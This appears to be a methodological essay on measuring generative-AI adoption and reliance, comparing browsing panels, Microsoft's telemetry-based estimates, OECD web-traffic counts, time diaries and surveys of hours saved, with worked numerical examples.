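*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses browsing records from over 200,000 US households between 2021 and 2024. The measurement company Comscore collected the records through software that households installed on a home computer in return for benefits such as free programs. The records give the web address, time and duration of each visit that lasted at least three seconds.

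The panel differs from the population. Households headed by someone aged 45 to 54 make up 38.6% of the sample but only 17.7% of US households with internet access. Blank and colleagues correct for this by reweighting on income and age together.

By the end of 2024, 16.3% of households had used ChatGPT at least once on the tracked computer, up from 9.3% a year earlier. ChatGPT's share of all browsing time rose from 0.14% to 0.40%. Blank and colleagues compare their results with a survey from the second half of 2024, in which 33.7% of respondents had used generative AI outside work. The survey figure should be somewhat higher because the survey covered more AI services and left out people over 64. But counting a household as a user if any member has tried ChatGPT should raise the Comscore figure. The researchers acknowledge that their data probably understates use because it leaves out phones.

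They also report a widening divide between groups. In the last quarter of 2024, 24.1% of the youngest households had used ChatGPT, compared with 10.6% of the oldest. The gap had grown from 7.8 to 13.5 percentage points in a year, but the youngest households were about 2.2 to 2.3 times as likely to have used it in both years. Between high-income and low-income households, the gap grew from 4.9 to 7.0 points while the ratio of their shares fell from 1.7 to 1.5, so whether the income divide is widening depends on which measure is used.

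Comscore's records contain no conversations, so Blank and colleagues inferred why people used ChatGPT from the other sites they visited around the same time. They used an AI model to sort 160,000 websites by main purpose. "Productive" sites included those for education, job hunting and shopping, while "leisure" sites included games and social media. The researchers then divided browsing into 30-minute intervals and marked those with a visit to ChatGPT, about 1.1% of all intervals in 2024. They compared these intervals with browsing at the same time of day by households of similar age and income that never used ChatGPT.

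Productive sites took up 80.1% of browsing time in the ChatGPT intervals, 25.2 percentage points more than in the comparison group. Leisure sites took up 7.6%, 13.7 points less. This method can show context that a chat log lacks. A student and an investor might ask ChatGPT the same question about pricing stock options, but one would have a course website open and the other a trading site.

But the labels are crude. Google had the largest excess in the ChatGPT intervals, at 16 points, and all time on Google counts as productive, even searches made for entertainment. Some of these visits may only be sign-ins to ChatGPT with a Google account. The researchers also count time on ChatGPT itself as productive in their main analysis. If they did the same here, that label produces part of the 25-point gap. And when someone asks ChatGPT a question and visits no other site, nothing in the data indicates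 what the question was for.

Blank and colleagues also estimated how ChatGPT changed the rest of people's browsing. Comparing users with non-users would be misleading, because someone who loses a job might both start using ChatGPT and spend more time online. They therefore predicted adoption from households' browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Households that had spent more time on sites whose functions ChatGPT could perform were more likely to try it later. Using only this predictable part of adoption, they estimate that ChatGPT multiplied leisure browsing by about 4.5 and left productive browsing unchanged. They conclude that it made productive online tasks 76% to 176% more efficient.

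Both estimates are very imprecise. The published statistics imply a 95% range of about 1.1 to 18 for the leisure multiple, and from a fall of more than 60% to almost a tripling for productive browsing. Total browsing also rose about 3.5-fold in the central estimate. If productive browsing stayed the same, the extra leisure browsing must have replaced something outside the data, such as sleep, television or time on a phone. A household that switched from watching videos on a phone to watching them on a computer would appear to have gained free time.

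### Comparing browser histories with self-reports

Another study compared people's recorded AI use with what they reported. According to PsyPost's *Most people rarely use AI*, researchers collected 90 days of browsing history from each of 499 students and 455 members of the public, covering more than 14 million website visits in total. AI sites made up 1% of the students' browsing and 0.44% of the public's. The correlation between self-reported and recorded AI use was only about 0.33.

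A small share of browsing can mean frequent use. Fourteen million visits by 954 people over 90 days is about 163 visits per person per day. If students and the public browsed equally often, 1% would be 1.6 AI visits a day for the average student, and 0.44% would be about five a week for the average member of the public. One visit to a chatbot can cover a long conversation, while a few minutes of shopping might produce 20 visits.

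The histories came from Chrome on desktop computers, with no phones or apps, as beSpacific's *AI is not popular, and AI users are unpleasant asshats* points out. The first half of that headline therefore goes beyond the evidence. (The second half refers to the study's finding that people with traits such as narcissism used AI more.)

It is tempting to treat the browser history as the truth and the 0.33 as a measure of how badly people remember. But the respondents may have been thinking of all their AI use, including use on their phones. Suppose that everyone reports their total use perfectly, that phone use is unrelated to desktop use, and that phone use varies three times as much from person to person. The correlation between total use and desktop use is then:

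1 ÷ √(1² + 3²) = 0.32

Perfect self-reports could therefore produce almost the same correlation as the study found. But people who use AI a lot on one device probably use it more on others too, which would raise the correlation. Faulty memory therefore probably explains some of the mismatch. We can't separate the two errors using the 0.33 correlation alone, but either would make a link between AI use and skills harder to detect.

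Self-reports often agree only weakly with logs for other technologies too. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined earlier comparisons for phones, social media and other digital media, and found an average correlation of 0.38 between self-reported and logged use. Questionnaires about "problematic" use, which ask about symptoms such as losing control, agreed with the logs even less, so they are a poor substitute for usage records when measuring intensity of use.

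### How Microsoft estimates AI use worldwide

Microsoft's *AI User Share* estimates the percentage of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI in each country. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which starts with Windows data and then adjusts for the people and devices missing from it. The steps below apply the method to an invented country with 20 million people aged 15 to 64.

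1. *Count AI users on Windows.* Microsoft calculates the share of Windows users who visited any of 19 listed AI sites and apps. It leaves out anyone with less than 90 minutes of activity in a month, because those people probably do most of their computing elsewhere. Suppose that 40% of the remaining users visited an AI site.

2. *Adjust for people who opt out.* If a country's users share diagnostic data less often than the world average, Microsoft mixes the country's result with the global one. Suppose that 20% of users share data in this country and 50% do worldwide. The country's own result then gets a weight of 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4, and the global result gets the other 0.6. With a global result of 20%, the new estimate is 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 20% = 28%.

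3. *Adjust for access to computers.* The country has 12 million active Windows devices. If Windows has 75% of the market, there are 12 ÷ 0.75 = 16 million computers and tablets, or 0.8 per working-age person. Microsoft converts this ratio to a scale on which the country with the fewest devices per person scores 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile scores 1. If those two countries have 0.05 and 1.05 devices per person, this one scores (0.8 − 0.05) ÷ (1.05 − 0.05) × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.775. The share of people who use AI on a computer is 28% × 0.775 = 21.7%.

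4. *Add phones.* Microsoft multiplies the computer figure by the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, which it takes from the analytics company StatCounter. If the ratio is 0.8, then 21.7% × 0.8 = 17.4% of people use AI on a phone.

5. *Remove the overlap.* Microsoft assumes that using AI on a computer makes a person neither more nor less likely to use it on a phone. The share who do both is then 21.7% × 17.4% = 3.8%, and the final estimate is 21.7% + 17.4% − 3.8% = 35.3%, or about 7.1 million people.

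Countries with fewer than 2 million people or too little Windows data get the average for a group of neighbours where possible. Burundi, Ethiopia and Eritrea, for example, all have a figure of 6.37%. This produces odd results when Misra and colleagues calculate AI use among people with internet access. In their published table, Burundi's share is 55%, higher than Ireland's 43%, because they divide a regional estimate of AI use by Burundi's own very low internet access.

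Several other adjustments are just as rough. Step 1 measures AI use among regular computer users, but step 3 applies the result to everyone with a computer, including the light users Microsoft removed. The score in step 3 is relative to other countries, so it would stay the same if every country doubled its number of computers. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the real overlap in step 5 is probably larger than they assume and that the final figure may be slightly too high. In the example, if everyone who used AI on a phone also used it on a computer, the total would be 21.7% instead of 35.3%.

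### Testing Microsoft's estimates

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that 17.8% of the world's working-age population and 31.3% of the US's used AI. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives 18.8% and 33.0% for the second quarter. The US share rose by 1.7 points, more than the world's 1.0, but the country's ranking stayed at 21st. The headline of MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) is misleading because only the ranking stalled.

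News reports of these figures also contain errors. IT之家 describes the worldwide rise as about 1%, but the rise was 1 percentage point, or 5.6% over the previous quarter. IT之家 also gives the first-quarter figure of 70.1% for the United Arab Emirates, while the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026) gives 73.3%.

Surveys suggest that Microsoft's US estimate is much too low. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, based on national surveys, found in August 2026 that 60.8% of people aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, though some of them may not have used it in the previous three months. The Ipsos poll from March found that 50% of all adults had used an AI service in a single week, while Microsoft's figure for the whole first quarter was only 31.3%. The Ipsos sample also included older people, who use AI less. Careless answers and AI search summaries might account for a few points of the difference,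 but hardly all of it.

One likely reason is the adjustment for phones, which assumes that people divide their AI use between phones and computers as they divide their web browsing. Someone who uses ChatGPT only through its phone app adds nothing to mobile web traffic, so the adjustment will be too small if many people use AI that way.

In China the gap is similar. AIport's *AI diffusion or AI visibility* compares Microsoft's estimate of 16.3% with official statistics for 2025, which put generative AI use at about 36.5% of the population. Misra and colleagues' published list of sites includes DeepSeek and several other Chinese services but not Doubao, a chatbot from TikTok's 
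owner, ByteDance. AIport also cites Anton Gorelkin, a member of the Russian parliament, who objected that Microsoft has had very little data from Russia since it left the market.

Misra and colleagues warn that their data is limited in Russia, Iran and part of China. Yet Microsoft's first-quarter report lists Iran and Russia among the 15 countries where AI use grew fastest, with increases of 31.4% and 24.6% since the first half of 2025. Because the data is limited, these increases could reflect a change in the set of computers that send data to Microsoft.

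Mixing in the global average can also create a false trend. In the invented country above, the global result has a weight of 0.6. If AI use on Windows rose by 3 points worldwide but stayed the same in this country, step 2 would still show a rise of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points. Misra and colleagues report that opting out is especially common in parts of Europe, so some of the measured growth in those countries may reflect growth elsewhere.

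AM 590 The Answer's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* notes that Microsoft has a vested interest, but a wish to exaggerate AI use would not explain why Microsoft's US estimate is so far below the surveys. The assumptions in the method are a more likely cause. Microsoft's figures are therefore more useful for following changes in countries with plenty of Windows data than for estimating how many people use AI. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), which republishes the figures, labels them as estimates scaled up from usage on Microsoft platforms, and anyone who quotes them should do the same.

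### Country estimates from web traffic

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses web traffic instead of the Windows data. For *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, its AI policy team took Similarweb's estimates of monthly visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites in 37 countries. The team counted each person once, even if they visited more than one of the sites, and divided each country's count by its total population.

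To remove duplicates, an analyst needs to know how many visitors the sites share. Suppose that out of every 100 residents, 24 visit ChatGPT, 10 visit Gemini and 3 visit Claude. Six visit both ChatGPT and Gemini, 2 visit both ChatGPT and Claude, and 1 visits both Gemini and Claude. One of these people visits all three. Subtracting the three overlaps removes that person once too often, so the analyst adds them back:

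24 + 10 + 3 − 6 − 2 − 1 + 1 = 29

Without this correction, the total would be 37. The OECD team leaves out other chatbots because it argues that nearly everyone who uses them also visits one of the main three. This may not hold for people whose employer provides only Copilot, or for teenagers who use only Character.AI. The correction applies to overlap between websites, so someone who opens ChatGPT on a laptop and in a phone's browser might still count twice if Similarweb fails to link the devices.

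By this measure, average use rose from about 18% of the population in January 2025 to 28% in January 2026. In Singapore it rose from 36% to 63%. The average visit lengthened from about 4.5 minutes in mid-2024 to over 5.5 minutes in early 2026, which suggests that people also used AI more intensively.

The OECD team says the data leaves out chatbot apps, AI inside other products and API requests. It adds that all its estimates depend on Similarweb's panel and modelling, and that those for small countries are less certain. If people switch from the ChatGPT website to the app, measured use will fall even though they use AI as much as before.

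The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* describes its results as broadly in line with other sources. Its average for the last quarter of 2025 was 27%, compared with 30% from Microsoft for the countries with data and just under 33% from a survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. But the OECD divides by everyone, including infants, while Microsoft divides by people aged 15 to 64. If 65 of every 100 residents, and 25 of the 27 who use chatbots, are in that age group, the OECD figure would be 25 ÷ 65 = 38% on Microsoft's definition. That would be higher than Microsoft's 30%, even though the OECD's measure should give a lower figure because it covers a single month and excludes apps.

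The OECD estimates correlate with Microsoft's at 0.78 across countries and with Eurostat's at 0.63. This is evidence that the sources rank countries in a similar order, but not that the percentages are accurate, because the 0.78 correlation would be the same if Microsoft's figure for every country were half the true value.

World Bank researchers have used web traffic to cover many more countries. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, by Liu and Wang, used data from Semrush, and the series has since grown to cover the 60 most visited AI tools. Misra and colleagues criticise the World Bank's ranking of countries by ChatGPT traffic per internet user, which puts Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis at the top. They suspect a few heavy users account for these countries' high rankings.

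Two countries can have the same number of ChatGPT visits per internet user even if very different shares of their internet users visit it. For example, if 200 people in a country with 50,000 internet users each visit ChatGPT 50 times a month, they make 10,000 visits, or 0.2 per internet user. If 5 million people in a country with 50 million internet users each visit twice a month, the rate is also 0.2. But only 0.4% of internet users visit ChatGPT in the first country, compared with 10% in the second. Traffic depends on both how many people visit and how often, so it cannot replace a count of visitors.

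Misra and colleagues also object that dividing by internet users ignores the third of the world's population without reliable access. The choice of denominator makes a large difference in poorer countries. They estimate that AI users make up 12% of Zambia's working-age population but 34% of its population with internet access. The first figure is the right measure of how much a country uses AI, while the second is better for judging whether people take it up once they are online.

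### What telemetry leaves out

Better panels and more accurate models could correct some of these errors, but several kinds of AI use leave little or no trace in telemetry:

- *Embedded AI.* A record of a visit to a search engine or an online word processor usually looks the same whether or not the person used AI there. Software that saves the page, such as GESIS Surf, can detect some of this use.
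- *API use.* When an airline's website sends customers' questions to an AI model, the customers' browsers record a visit to the airline. Coding agents that run outside a browser, like Dana's, are also missing from browsing data.
- *Shared devices.* Comscore's records identify a computer, not the person at the keyboard, so they cannot show which members of a household use ChatGPT.
- *Offline models.* People can download some AI models and run them on their own computers. After the download, their use produces no web traffic.
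- *The difference between opening a page and relying on it.* Browsing records show how long someone spent on ChatGPT, but not whether they delegated anything. Like chat logs, they also cannot show whether the person could have done the task alone.

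## Measuring time spent with AI and time saved by it

Browsing records show how many minutes a chatbot was open on one computer. Researchers have to ask people how much of their whole day involves AI. They can ask them to estimate a typical week or to describe one particular day. Describing a day usually produces better data.

### How a time diary works

In a time diary, the respondent goes through one day in order, usually the day before, and gives the start and end of every activity. The main US example is the American Time Use Survey (ATUS), which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has run continuously since January 2003. According to the BLS's *Supporting Statement B_ATUS (1220-0175)*, interviewers fill in a grid of activities through ordinary conversation instead of reading out fixed questions. They ask for more detail when an answer is too vague to classify, and the software prevents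 them from leaving the diary while any cell is empty.

If researchers instead asked Dana, the data analyst, how many hours she uses AI in a typical week, she would have to decide what counts as AI, remember each occasion, guess how long it lasted and choose a week to call typical. Her estimates for work, sleep, housework and everything else could also add up to more than the 168 hours in a week. In a diary, each activity helps her remember the next one, and the entries have to fill exactly 24 hours. She also has less reason to give flattering answers, because she can't tell from "what did you do next?" what the researchers are interested in.

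The drawback is that one day may be unusual for a person, though this matters little for a population average. If 1,000 people each use AI on one day in five, about 200 will have used it on the day they describe, which gives the right daily rate of use. But anyone who used the diaries to classify individuals would wrongly count the other 800 as people who don't use AI.

Brody, Schwindt and colleagues (2026), in *AI Tool Use Among Osteopathic Medical Students*, measured how much AI use varies from one diary entry to the next. They texted students at two US medical schools every three days for three weeks in spring 2025, asking how many minutes they had studied in the past 72 hours and for how many they had used AI. The 64 students who replied averaged 35.8 minutes of AI use in 185.6 minutes of study, or 19%. Lasting differences between students accounted for only 47% of the variation in AI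 use, and the rest came from changes in the same student's use. A single entry is therefore a poor guide to one person's habits. By the standard formula for repeated measurements, an average of seven entries would be much more reliable:

7 × 0.47 ÷ (1 + 6 × 0.47) = 0.86

The students gave totals instead of listing their activities in order, so the study lost some of the advantages of a full diary. Their answers also look too low, since 185.6 minutes in 72 hours is about one hour of study a day, which is hard to believe of medical students. Some may have answered for a single day. The 19% could still be about right if they used the same period for both numbers. But only 5% of the students invited took part, and keen AI users may have been more likely to join.

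### Why AI use disappears from a diary

ATUS respondents report what they did, who they were with and where they were, as Rinderknecht and Pastoor (2026) describe in *Studying Americans' Social Lives Using IPUMS ATUS Data*. People usually name the purpose of an activity and not the tools they used. Dana's diary for Thursday might include these entries:

| Diary entry | Duration | AI use during it |
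|---|---|---|
| Working at main job | 8 hours | 12 minutes instructing a coding agent and checking its script, 8 minutes with Copilot |
| Preparing dinner | 45 minutes | 3 minutes asking ChatGPT about a recipe |
| Writing to her landlord | 30 minutes | 10 minutes asking ChatGPT about tenancy law |

Dana used AI for 33 minutes, but this doesn't appear in any of her diary entries. The two hours the agent ran are also missing, because a diary covers only what the respondent did.

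BLS already has this problem with childcare. A father who cooks while watching a toddler will probably report only the cooking, so interviewers ask about childcare separately after the diary. They would need to ask about AI use separately too.

### The AI questions proposed for 2027

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) proposed such questions in a Federal Register notice on 10 July 2026. They would form a *module*, a temporary set of questions at the end of the regular interview. District of Columbia Sociological Society's *Comment on changes to American Time Use Survey* (2026) quotes the notice at length. The module would start in January 2027, run for two years and identify:

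- whether people have used AI tools
- the tasks for which they use AI
- how AI use varies between demographic and occupational groups
- how AI use relates to time spent on work, education, household production and leisure.

The stated purpose is to fill a gap, since no federal survey links people's AI use to a detailed record of their activities.

The comment period closed on 8 September. BLS also needs clearance from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that approves federal surveys. FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026) reported in July that BLS was still seeking this clearance. BLS does not seem to have received it by early December, so the January start is not certain.

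The quoted notice lists topics but not the questions, although BLS offered the draft to anyone who asked. The wording will determine what the module can measure. If interviewers asked whether Dana had used AI and for what, they would record that she used it for cooking, writing letters and work. If they went through her diary and asked about each entry, they would find 9 hours and 15 minutes of activities that involved AI. They would have to ask how many minutes she spent using AI to get the figure of 33 minutes. An analyst with the entry-by-entry answers could easily mistake 9 hours of activities for 9 hours of AI use.

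There is a precedent in an earlier module on leave from work, which BLS planned as a follow-up to some of the information in respondents' diaries, according to the American Economic Association's *2024 ATUS leave job flexibilities module invites comments*.

The module may also have to avoid the term "artificial intelligence", because Census Bureau interviewers conduct ATUS. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) found that, because of an executive order, the bureau's survey of businesses has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" since 19 October. The business survey explains that SI was formerly called AI, but someone hearing the new term in an interview might not connect it with the chatbot they used for a recipe.

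### Work hours assisted and work hours saved

The Real-Time Population Survey already asks about time, though only at work and without a diary. It produces two series, both as a share of all the hours employed adults work.

The first is *hours assisted*. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, people who used generative AI for their job in the previous week report whether they used it on one workday, more than one, or every workday. They then choose one of four bands for how long they were "actively using it" on such a day. The lowest band ends at a quarter of an hour, the second at one hour and the third at four hours, and the top band covers anything longer.

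These answers give a range, and the researchers take the middle of it. Suppose someone works 40 hours over five days and answers "more than one" and "15 minutes to 1 hour":

lowest: 2 days × 15 minutes = 30 minutes

highest: 4 days × 60 minutes = 240 minutes

midpoint: 135 minutes, or 5.6% of 40 hours

The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3% to 10%. If this person's use rose from 20 to 50 minutes on each of those days, the estimate would not change. The range is also wide for the whole workforce. In late 2024, Bick and colleagues estimated that people used generative AI in between 1% and 5% of all US work hours.

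The second series is *hours saved*. The same people estimate how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work last week without generative AI. The answers range from less than one hour to more than four. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* divides each person's answer by the hours that person worked. In November 2024, this gave an average saving of 5.4% for users, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Non-users count as zero, which brought the average for all workers down to 1.4%.

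| | Early reading | Second quarter of 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours assisted | 4.1% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| Hours saved | 1.4% | 2.2% | 2.1% |

The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the figures for hours assisted up to the second quarter, and Harvard University's tracker gives those for August. The 2.1% of work hours in August equals about 50 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week.

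Small groups give much less stable results. For workers in production occupations, the share of hours assisted by AI rose from 3.2% to 5.7% in one quarter of 2025 and fell to 3.7% in the next. Their jobs are unlikely to have changed that quickly.

The U.S. Census Bureau asked a similar question about extra hours in March 2026. Of the workers who had used AI in the previous week, 25% reported saving less than an hour, 31% one to two hours, 15% three to four hours and 15% more than four. Another 10% reported saving no time, and 3% said AI made their work take longer. The average for all users is about 1.9 hours if those who saved more than four hours saved 5 each, and about 2.6 if they saved 10. Past-week users were 38.5% of workers, so the time saved comes to between 1.8% and 2.5% of all work hours, assuming a 40-hour week. The Real-Time Population Survey's 2.2% is within that range. The agreement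 suggests that people answer the question consistently, but they could all be misjudging how long the work would have taken without AI.

### Whether the extra-hours question measures dependence

The question about time saved comes closest of these survey questions to the definition of dependence, which is the result with AI minus the result without it. It holds the result fixed and measures the difference in hours. This works reasonably well for someone who writes a summary in 20 minutes with AI and remembers that it used to take an hour.

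Asking people how many extra hours their work would have taken without AI works badly for a café owner who uses a chatbot to prepare a payroll tax return, which he never learned to do. However many extra hours he had, he could not have finished it without learning how or finding help. His closest answer is "more than 4 hours", which is also the right answer for an accountant who would have needed five. If the survey asks about a week in which he had no return to file, it may count him as a non-user with no time saved.

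Suppose a copy editor catches 98% of errors with a chatbot and 96% without it. She reads every text herself either way, so if asked how much extra time she would have needed without the chatbot, she might answer none. That answer leaves out the errors she would have missed.

People also do work with AI that they would otherwise skip. A marketing manager might truthfully answer that a market report she produced with AI would have taken her ten more hours by hand. But if she lost access to AI, she would probably not write the report at all, so her employer would go without it and she would spend no extra time working.

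Skill atrophy makes the answers even harder to interpret. Suppose a programmer needs one hour for a task with AI and three hours without it, so AI saves him two hours. After two years without practice, he would need five hours unaided. The true saving has doubled to four hours although the AI is no better, so growth in hours saved can reflect lost skill as well as higher productivity. But if he doesn't realize he has slowed down and still believes he would need three hours, he will report saving two, and the change won't show up in the survey.

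Hours saved is therefore best read as workers' own estimate of how much AI speeds up work they could still do without it. It gives little information about the people who depend on AI most, who could not do the work without it.

### Comparing home conversations with time use

The Real-Time Population Survey's hours series don't cover AI use at home. In ATLAS, Iscenko and colleagues studied home use indirectly by matching non-work conversations with Gemini and AI Mode to the ATUS list of activities. They found AI use in activities that take up about 98% of Americans' waking time.

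The 98% measures the variety of subjects people ask about, not the share of the day they spend using AI. Once enough people have asked for a recipe, all the time Americans spend cooking counts towards the total, including time spent by people who have never used a chatbot.

Iscenko and colleagues also compared each activity's share of conversations with its share of time. Activities that take more time generally account for more conversations, but government services and civic obligations had almost 20 times the share of conversations expected from their share of time. The sample included the US tax deadline, which may have raised the figure.

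A share of conversations is not a share of time spent with AI, because some conversations are much longer than others. In this invented example, a group of people uses AI for two activities:

| | Cooking | Government forms |
|---|---|---|
| Total time on the activity | 100 hours | 5 hours |
| Conversations with AI | 40 | 10 |
| Length of each conversation | 2 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Share of conversations | 80% | 20% |
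| Share of time with AI | 40% | 60% |
| Part of the activity spent with AI | 1.3% | 40% |

Cooking accounts for most of the conversations, but people spend more time with AI on the forms. Measuring how far AI has entered an activity requires the last row, which depends on both the length of the conversations and the time the same people spent on the activity. ATLAS and ATUS don't provide both for the same people, because ATLAS has conversations from Google's users and ATUS has diaries from other people.

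ATLAS also reports that nearly half of conversations about medical, legal, financial and government matters take place outside nine-to-five business hours, when many offices are closed. But a person who sleeps eight hours a night is awake for 112 hours a week, and only 40 of those (36%) are weekday office hours. If just over half of the conversations take place during office hours, people have them disproportionately while offices are open.

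Iscenko and colleagues estimate that AI could be worth about $100 billion a year to US households if it saved people an average of 30 minutes a week. For 267 million adults, that is about 6.9 billion hours a year, valued at roughly $14 an hour. The 30 minutes is an assumption, and ATLAS has no measurements of time saved. If the real saving were 5 minutes, the same calculation would give about $17 billion. The Comscore study's estimate of extra leisure browsing is too imprecise to determine the real saving.

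### When more delegation means less time with AI

Time spent with AI, even when measured perfectly, can fall as people delegate more to it. Suppose an office worker writes ten reports a week, and each takes an hour by hand. She starts using a chatbot and now spends ten minutes per report on prompting and correcting. A year later she gives the job to an agent. She spends one minute starting each report, and the agent finishes it while she does something else. She works 40 hours a week the whole time.

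| | By hand | With a chatbot | With an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her time with AI per week | 0 | 100 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Hours assisted, by the survey's method | 0% | 7.8% | 1.6% |
| True time saved per week | 0 | 8.3 hours | 9.8 hours |
| Her answer on extra hours needed | Not asked | More than 4 | More than 4 |
| Reports delegated | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

When she switches to the agent, her time with AI falls by 90% and the survey's estimate of hours assisted falls by about 80%. Her answer about extra hours stays the same because her savings before and after the switch are both in the top bracket. Neither series would show that she has stopped writing reports. If the agent started each report on a schedule, she might not remember using AI that week.

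An ATUS diary would not show the change either, because she would still record her eight hours at the office as work. A diary might show that someone no longer spends 40 minutes at home planning a trip, but not whether an agent took over the planning or the person stopped travelling.

The latest national figures loosely fit this pattern. Between the second quarter of 2026 and August, hours assisted fell by 16% while hours saved fell by only about 3%. A shift from chatbots to agents could cause this, but a fall in the share of workers using generative AI for their jobs, from 45.2% to 40.5%, accounts for more than half of the drop in hours assisted. The time of year or a change in who answered the survey could also have contributed. The brackets are too wide to determine much about the rest of the drop.

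A count of tasks would catch what a count of hours misses:

delegation rate = tasks AI completed from start to finish ÷ tasks the person was responsible for

For the office worker, this share rises from 0% to 100% when she switches to the agent. Surveys could measure it by listing a worker's main tasks, as the Real-Time Population Survey already does, and asking whether each one was done last week by the worker alone, by the worker with AI's help, or by AI alone. A provider's logs could supply only part of the numerator, such as finished reports that began with a single human instruction.

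## Counting each person once and combining the sources

Surveys, chat logs, browsing records and time diaries each supply part of an estimate of how much a population relies on AI. To combine them, an analyst has to know how often the same person appears in several providers' records. Each provider counts that person as a user, so the providers' user counts add up to more than the number of people who use AI.

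### From service shares to a number of people

In the March 2026 poll for Epoch AI, Ipsos asked 2,021 US adults which AI services they had used in the past week:

| Service | Used it | Did not use it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 31% | 69% |
| Google Gemini | 21% | 79% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 11% | 89% |
| Meta AI | 8% | 92% |
| Grok | 5% | 95% |
| Claude | 3% | 97% |
| Perplexity | 2% | 98% |
| Character.AI | 1% | 99% |
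| DeepSeek | 1% | 99% |
| Other | 2% | 98% |

The shares of adults who had used each service add up to 85%, but only 50% of adults had used any service, so the average user had used 1.7 services (85 ÷ 50). Between 4% and 10% of adults had only seen Gemini's search summaries. If all of them also used another service, not counting them as Gemini users would lower the average to between 1.5 and 1.6.

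An analyst who had only the ten separate shares could still put limits on the total share of people who used any service. It would be lowest, at 31%, if everyone who used another service also used ChatGPT, and highest, at 85%, if nobody used more than one. This range is too wide to be much use.

A common shortcut is to assume that using one service makes a person neither more nor less likely to use another, as Microsoft does when it combines AI use on computers and phones. The analyst multiplies together the shares of people who did *not* use each service:

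0.69 × 0.79 × 0.89 × 0.92 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98 = 38.7%

That leaves 61.3% who used at least one service, which is 11 percentage points too high because people who use one service are more likely than others to use a second.

The overlap could simply reflect some people avoiding AI altogether, so it doesn't show that using ChatGPT leads people to try Gemini. If 40% of adults never use AI and the other 60% choose each service independently, ChatGPT's share among those 60% would be 31 ÷ 60 = 52%, Gemini's would be 35%, and so on. The same multiplication then gives a total of 49.5% of all adults, almost exactly what Ipsos found.

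The average of 1.7 also doesn't show how many people use several services. If everyone who used more than one used exactly two, then 35% of adults did so (85 − 50). If they instead used six each, on average, the figure would be 7%. Between 14% and 70% of AI users could therefore have used more than one service. Epoch AI lets anyone download the individual answers, so researchers can count these people directly.

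An analyst with complete information on how the services' users overlap could subtract the overlaps, as the OECD did for three chatbot websites. But ten services have 1,013 possible combinations of two or more. It is much simpler to ask each person about every service and count everyone who ticked at least one.

### Why measures of multi-provider use disagree

*Multi-provider use* means one person using several providers' services in the same period. Published figures range from a small minority of users to most users, largely because some researchers count anyone who has tried a service and others count only regular users.

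Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) lists the shares of adults who "ever use" seven chatbots. They add up to 116%. Since 49% of adults in the same survey use any chatbot, the average is 116 ÷ 49 = 2.4 each. (Pew asked about most of the chatbots in separate halves of its sample, but this doesn't bias the average.)

*Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?* (Kaye, 2026) reports a survey for the company Inflection AI of 1,000 Americans who had used a chatbot in the past week. Arcep (2026), the French telecoms regulator, asked 4,145 people about generative AI in an official survey. *Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026) and *GenAI Chatbots* (Apptopia, 2026) both use app data from the analytics company Apptopia, but the second applies a stricter definition of use. *Online Market Overview Dec 2025*, from UKOM, the industry body that oversees online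 audience measurement in the UK, covers people there aged 15 and over.

| Source | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kaye | Uses the chatbot or once used it regularly | 4.2 per user |
| Pew Research Center | Ever uses it | 2.4 per user |
| Ipsos | Used it in the past week | 1.7 per user |
| UKOM | Visited its site or app in a month, on tracked devices | At least 1.3 per user |
| Kaye | Uses it at least once a day | 1.8 per user, median 1 |
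| Arcep | Uses several generative AI services | 51% of users |
| Blacker | Opened the app at least once | About 20% of users have two or more |
| Apptopia | Opened the app at least five times in a month | 14% of users have two or more |

The number of chatbots people use depends heavily on the definition of use. Kaye's respondents had regularly used an average of 4.2 chatbots at some time, but the typical respondent used only one every day. Kaye concludes that most people use multiple chatbots, which is true of trial and past use but not of daily use. The 4.2 is also high because the list included Apple's Siri, which 45% ticked, and because the respondents take online surveys for money.

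Apptopia's headline figure, that 86% of people use just one chatbot, has the opposite problem. It covers only phone apps in the United States, so someone who uses the ChatGPT app at home and Copilot on an office computer counts as a one-chatbot user.

The right definition depends on the question. An estimate of how many people could cope if one company's service failed can reasonably include everyone who has tried a rival, because they already know how to use it. A study of how people divide their work between chatbots should count only regular use. Removing duplicates from a count of weekly users requires the overlap among weekly users. Dividing a weekly total by Pew's 2.4 would make the count too low.

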